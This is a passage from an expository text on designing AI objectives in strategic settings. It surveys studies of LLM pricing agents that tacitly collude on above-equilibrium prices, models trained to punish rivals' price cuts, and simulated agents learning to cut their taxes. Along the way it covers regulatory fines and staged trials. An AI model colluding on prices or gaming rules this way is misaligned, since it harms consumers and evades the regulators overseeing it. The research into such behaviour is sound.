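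Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm (2006), in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to*, studied when a leader can calculate the best commitment. The leader can do this quickly if there is one follower whose payoffs it knows. For each action the follower could take, the leader finds its own best strategy among those that make that action a best response for the follower. It then chooses whichever of these strategies earns it the most. In the supplier's case, the best strategy that leads to small orders is to rush every time, which earns 2. The best one that leads to large orders is to deliver carefully half the time, which earns 3.5, so the supplier chooses that.

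The problem becomes NP-hard with three players, or when the leader does not know which of several types of follower it faces. An AI system released to the public usually faces many people of unknown types. Hardness results concern the most difficult cases, so a designer may still be able to solve a small or well-structured problem. But if a computer cannot find the equilibrium of a large game, there is little reason to expect the people and programs playing the game to find it.

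Conitzer and Oesterheld note that, with two players, it is easier to compute an equilibrium of a repeated game than of a game played once. But the other player may play a different equilibrium from the one computed.

### When the others learn by trial and error

A no-regret learner can be fairly predictable even though it does not calculate an equilibrium. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, show that a player facing one such learner can secure an average payoff arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value. The player repeats the same commitment, and the learner drifts towards the best response to it. If the supplier delivers carefully 51% of the time, a learning buyer comes to order a lot. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the player can do no better than this on average.

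The guarantee fails when there are two learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which the player gets less than the Stackelberg value. That value assumes that the learners reach a Nash equilibrium with each other, but their actions may instead become correlated, as if both were watching the same traffic light. The paper proves a weaker guarantee that allows for such correlation.

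These results describe the long run, which may be too far away to matter. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) simulates learning programs setting prices for two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets all the customers and the equilibrium price is close to cost. When neither program could calculate what other prices would have earned, the market took a median of about 600,000 periods to settle near that price, or about 68 years if sellers changed their prices every hour. When both programs could calculate this, they settled within 10,000 periods. Two copies of one popular algorithm, UCB, still charged close to the maximum price after 10 million periods.

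Simple programs can also settle on high prices because their model of demand is wrong. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies firms that try random prices, use the results to estimate demand with a faulty model, and then charge the price that looks best under that model. If their early prices are similar enough, all the firms end up charging more than the competitive price, without communicating or punishing each other.

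The price market from the section on strategic delegation shows how a faulty model might do this. Demand for firm 1 is 1 − p₁ + p₂/2, production costs nothing, and the equilibrium price is 2/3. Suppose both prices have moved together and firm 1 ignores its rival's price. It sees sales fall by only 1/2 for each unit increase in its own price, concludes that demand is 1 − p₁/2, and charges 1, which is also what a monopolist who owned both firms would charge. If firm 2 stayed at 1, firm 1 could earn more by cutting its price to 3/4, but it cannot tell this from its model.

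### Language models and the wording of instructions

A language model has no fixed rule for updating its choices, so a designer has less theory to rely on. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms in runs of 300 periods. Each firm had its own agent, which received past prices, the firm's sales and profits, and the agent's earlier notes. With a unit cost of 1, the equilibrium price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

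All the agents were told to maximise long-run profit and explore different pricing strategies. One version of the instructions added that they should not do anything that "undermine[s] profitability". The other mentioned risky or aggressive options and noted that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Across 21 runs of each version, both led to prices above equilibrium. Prices were much higher under the first version, sometimes above the monopoly price, and averaged about 1.69 under the second.

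When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether undercutting sells more, all of them said yes, whichever instructions they had, so the second version did not simply tell the agents something new. The wording seems instead to have changed what they paid attention to, since agents with the first version wrote more about avoiding price wars. The researchers also tested whether such notes affected prices. Prices rose when they reset finished runs to an earlier period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran the period again.

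In theory, firms that care less about the future have less reason to keep prices high, so Fish and colleagues changed the second version to tell agents to prefer earlier profits. The average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often than before. An owner who chooses instructions by reasoning about a rational profit maximiser could easily be wrong about what the agents will do.

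Owners may also disagree about which instructions to use. When an agent with the first version competed against one with the second, the agent with the second version charged less and earned more. This doesn't prove that an owner using the first version would gain by switching. The owner would have to compare the profit after switching with what each agent earns when both use the first version.

### Do the results carry over to other models?

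Later experiments confirm that wording affects prices, but the price levels differ between experiments. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions, and prices averaged 1.79. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found higher prices with the first version than with the second, which produced an average price below the equilibrium level.

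The information a model receives also affects the prices it sets. Bichler and colleagues found that models with full price histories, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high even in the market for identical goods. Models that received only summaries of their own results, and updated their pricing every 25 periods, lowered prices towards cost when they faced copies of themselves. In a market with differentiated goods, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices more than any other single change. Asking the model for a range of prices with probabilities instead of one price made little difference.

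In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four firms received the same instruction but used cheap models from different companies. The table shows how much of the gap between equilibrium and monopoly profit the firms captured when all four used the same model.

| Model used by all four firms | Share of the gap captured |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
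| GPT-5 nano | None |

GPT-5 nano's score reflects prices that drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, not competition. Mixing models did not lower profits in general. Adding Gemini, which started with the highest prices, tended to raise profits, while adding Claude, which lowered its prices when its rivals did, tended to reduce them. Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek in mixed markets because they charged slightly less and took its customers.

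Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that some differences between agents lower prices. They used versions of DeepSeek-R1 and varied the agents' patience, access to data and number.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data, one with less | 7% |
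| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The two studies are compatible, because Lee varied who made the model, while Keppo and colleagues mostly varied the agent's goals or information. But they don't give a designer a reliable rule of thumb, because four sellers are enough to reduce high prices with one model but not with another. A designer therefore has to test the models that rivals use, and repeat the test when those models change.

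### Is anyone enforcing the high price?

High prices can have different causes that call for different remedies. In a cartel, firms keep prices high because rivals would punish anyone who undercut them. But prices can also be high because the agents misread the market, in which case nobody would punish a firm that cut its price.

Fish and colleagues found that agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did, which they read as a sign of punishment. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, object that a firm maximising only its current profit would also partly match a rival's price cut. They found the same statistical pattern in a model they had told to consider only the current period.

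Their own test copies a running market and forces one agent to cut its price in the copy. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the test lowers one price to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, it has followed the whole cut. A firm maximising its current profit would follow between 29% and 44% of it. The response counts as enforcement only if it exceeds this level and the cut is unprofitable.

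Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which makes choices that earned more reward more likely. Some trained against a rival that copied their last price, and others against a rival that often undercut them. When each type then played against its own copy, both typically charged about twice their cost and earned about one and a half times the equilibrium profit, so nobody could have told them apart by their prices. But the first type ignored a 10% price cut, so undercutting it was profitable. The second type learned to match cuts, which made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

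Without special training, language models rarely punished price cuts. GPT-5.2 did follow cuts in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and the sessions were shorter than those of Fish and colleagues. Many of the other models seemed to fix on particular numbers. When Tran and Yu expressed all prices in a currency unit a tenth as large, which should not affect pricing decisions, six of seven model set-ups moved to a different price level relative to the equilibrium. The punishment test forces only a one-period cut, so it could miss an agent that punishes only persistent undercutting.

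Garra compared three ways for a regulator to bring prices down. A warning in the agents' instructions reduced prices but left many above equilibrium. Deducting expected legal damages from the profits of firms that overcharged brought prices close to equilibrium and removed the clear difference between the two sets of instructions. Adding a third seller that set prices at random lowered prices most. The study used one inexpensive model, but it suggests that a regulator should rely more on changing what agents earn, or whom they face, than on how owners word their instructions.

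### When many users share one intermediary

Rivals may all use the same pricing service, or agents built on the same model, and that shared service or model could then coordinate their choices. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, ask which games still have a single predicted outcome when players can hand their decisions to an intermediary, whatever its objective.

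They consider a weak intermediary and a strong one. The weak one cannot punish a player who leaves, so the others continue as planned. Suppose it chooses each combination of actions a with probability μ(a). Player i stays if

Σ μ(a) × uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ μ(a) × uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) for every action b,

where uᵢ is the player's payoff and a₋ᵢ is what the others do. The right-hand side is what the player would get by always doing b instead. The strong intermediary can turn everyone else against a player who leaves. Players then stay as long as they get at least what they could guarantee themselves against hostile opponents.

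The prisoner's dilemma from the section on the common good can represent two firms choosing between a high price (cooperating) and a low one (defecting). Both get 3 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If the prices differ, the cheaper firm gets 5 and the other gets 0. Under a weak intermediary, the only possible outcome is that both charge the low price, because each firm does better that way whatever the other charges. A strong intermediary can keep both prices high by threatening that if one firm leaves, the other will cut its price. Each firm gets 3 by staying and can guarantee itself only 1 by leaving.

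Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that a game has a single outcome under a strong intermediary exactly when it has a particular structure, which they call an *enforcement game*. It must be possible to rescale the players' payoffs so that one combination of actions meets three conditions:

- it gives every player the same payoff;
- each player can guarantee at least that payoff by choosing their own part of it;
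- every other combination gives the players a lower total.

Any other plan lowers the total, so at least one player would get less than they can guarantee themselves, and would leave.

The pricing game fails the third condition, since high prices raise the firms' total from 2 to 6. A regulator could change this by fining a firm whenever it charges the high price. A fine above 2 makes two high prices worse for the firms than two low ones. But with a fine of 2.5, the intermediary could have the firms take turns charging the high price. Each would average (5 − 2.5)/2 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 it gets when both charge the low price. The fine has to exceed 3 to rule this out.

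A weak intermediary is easier to guard against. In the stag hunt, if one hunter gets a bonus slightly above 3, the only possible outcome is that both hunt stag, even though hunter 2 has no dominant action. The result also covers no-regret learning programs, because their average play can end up only at outcomes that a weak intermediary could sustain. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg study two-player contests in which each side spends effort to win a prize. They find that broad classes of these contests already have only one outcome that a weak intermediary could sustain, provided there is an equilibrium in which each side's effort is its only best response. In those cases, the intermediary could not persuade both sides to hold back.

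The theorem assumes that players use standard game theory to compare delegation with acting alone. Agents that are copies of one model might reason differently. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that an agent facing its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma might conclude that the copy will make the same choice, and so cooperate. Standard game theory rejects this reasoning because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. If some AI systems follow it anyway, two firms using them could keep prices high without any intermediary or threat.

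### Simulating the responses first

When theory cannot predict the responses, a designer can simulate them with artificial agents. An early example is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues presented in 2020. Simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses, and learned by reinforcement which actions paid best, while a planner learned which tax rates gave a good combination of equality and productivity. The workers also learned to reduce their taxes, for example by alternating between high and low incomes. More recent work, such as the *LLM Economist* (2025), uses language models with invented personal backgrounds as the workers.

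A simulation is good at exposing loopholes that the artificial agents can find, before those loopholes harm anyone. It also allows tests that would be impossible in a real market, such as Tran and Yu's forced price cuts. But agents learn to use only the strategies they try. In Tran and Yu's experiments, a price war would have stopped the cheating rival and earned more, but the language models almost never tried one and so never learned to use it. Simpler programs that tried every price learned the strategy in 49 of 50 runs, though they had about 30 times as much experience.

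A simulation can also stop too soon. In one experiment by Bichler and colleagues, a language model kept its price high for about 200 periods while a learning program undercut it. The language model then began to cut its price too, and both prices fell most of the way towards cost. A designer who had stopped the simulation after 100 periods would have forecast high prices.

A designer should be wary of a result that changes with something irrelevant, such as the currency unit, or with the model that plays the sellers, as in Lee's experiment. In the second case, a designer who does not know which model the real sellers will use should prefer an objective that does reasonably well with all of them.

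### Trying the objective on a few people

In a staged trial, designers release the system to a small group and then to larger ones. Because the trial involves real people, it can reveal responses that nobody thought to simulate. But people also respond to their surroundings, most of which will not have changed in the early stages, so they may respond differently once the system is widely used.

In the first section's example, self-driving cars always yield to pedestrians. Suppose human drivers fail to yield one time in 100, and pedestrians cannot tell which cars are self-driving. If a share s of cars is self-driving, a pedestrian who steps out faces an average risk of 0.01 × (1 − s) that the car won't yield. Crossing is worthwhile only when this risk is below 1/1,001, so pedestrians keep waiting until about 90% of cars are self-driving. Trials in which 5%, 20% or even 80% of cars were self-driving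 would show no change in behaviour. If pedestrians could easily recognise the self-driving cars, they could exploit them from the start, and a small trial would show this.

Lee cites a real example from research by Assad and colleagues (2024) on pricing software at German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. A trial that gave the software to only one station in each pair would not have detected the effect.

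The designer can reduce this problem by running the trial in whole towns instead of among scattered individuals, so that everyone in a trial town faces the new system. With only a few towns, though, it is harder to tell the system's effect from chance. A trial has probably missed part of the response if behaviour is still changing when it ends, or if the effect per user grows as more people join.

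People who know they are in a trial may also hide what they would do later. For example, a seller who finds a trick that raises its ranking may save it until the platform has adopted the new rule everywhere, because using it earlier would give the platform a chance to fix the problem.

### Guarding against the worst response

A designer who cannot predict the response can choose the objective whose worst outcome is best. This is most useful when a bad outcome would be severe or hard to reverse, but it can lower the designer's expected payoff. Suppose the designer gains 10 if both hunters hunt stag and nothing otherwise, and can exclude the bad equilibrium only by always paying one hunter a bonus of slightly more than 3. The bonus guarantees the designer almost 7. Without it, the designer expects 10 times the probability of the good equilibrium, so the bonus raises the expected payoff only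 if that probability is below about 70%.

The protection covers only the responses the designer has considered. In the pricing game, a regulator who considers only Nash equilibria sees no need for a fine, while one who also allows for a strong intermediary needs a fine above 3. If firms then charge high prices anyway, the regulator knows that it failed to consider some possible response.

Excessive caution is harder to notice. A designer who always pays the bonus sees both hunters hunt stag every time, and never learns whether they would have hunted stag without it. To find out, the designer could withdraw the bonus in a few places where a failure would do little harm.

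### Revising the objective later

A designer can also release the system, watch what happens and correct the objective. The correction can then draw on how everyone behaves once the system is in full use, but it comes only after any harm has begun. Repeated correction can settle on a poor rule, as retraining sometimes does. People who expect a revision also have a reason to influence it.

Suppose delivery software pays a courier a bonus of 30 for delivering 120 parcels in a month instead of the required 100. The courier considers the extra effort equivalent to losing 20, so it is worth making if the rule stays the same. But if the software uses each month's deliveries as the next month's minimum, a courier who delivers 120 in the first month earns 30 and then has to deliver 120 in the second month without a bonus. Over the two months, the courier ends up 10 worse off, and so does better by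 delivering only 100 each month. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

If the software records that a courier delivered 100 parcels, its designer might conclude that the courier could not deliver more. But if many couriers stop just short of the number that would raise their targets, that would suggest they are holding back.

The designer could promise to keep each target fixed for a year, which would restore the incentive but delay correcting mistakes. The software could instead base each courier's target on what the others deliver. Couriers would then not raise their own targets by working harder, but they could still keep everyone's target low by agreeing to hold back.
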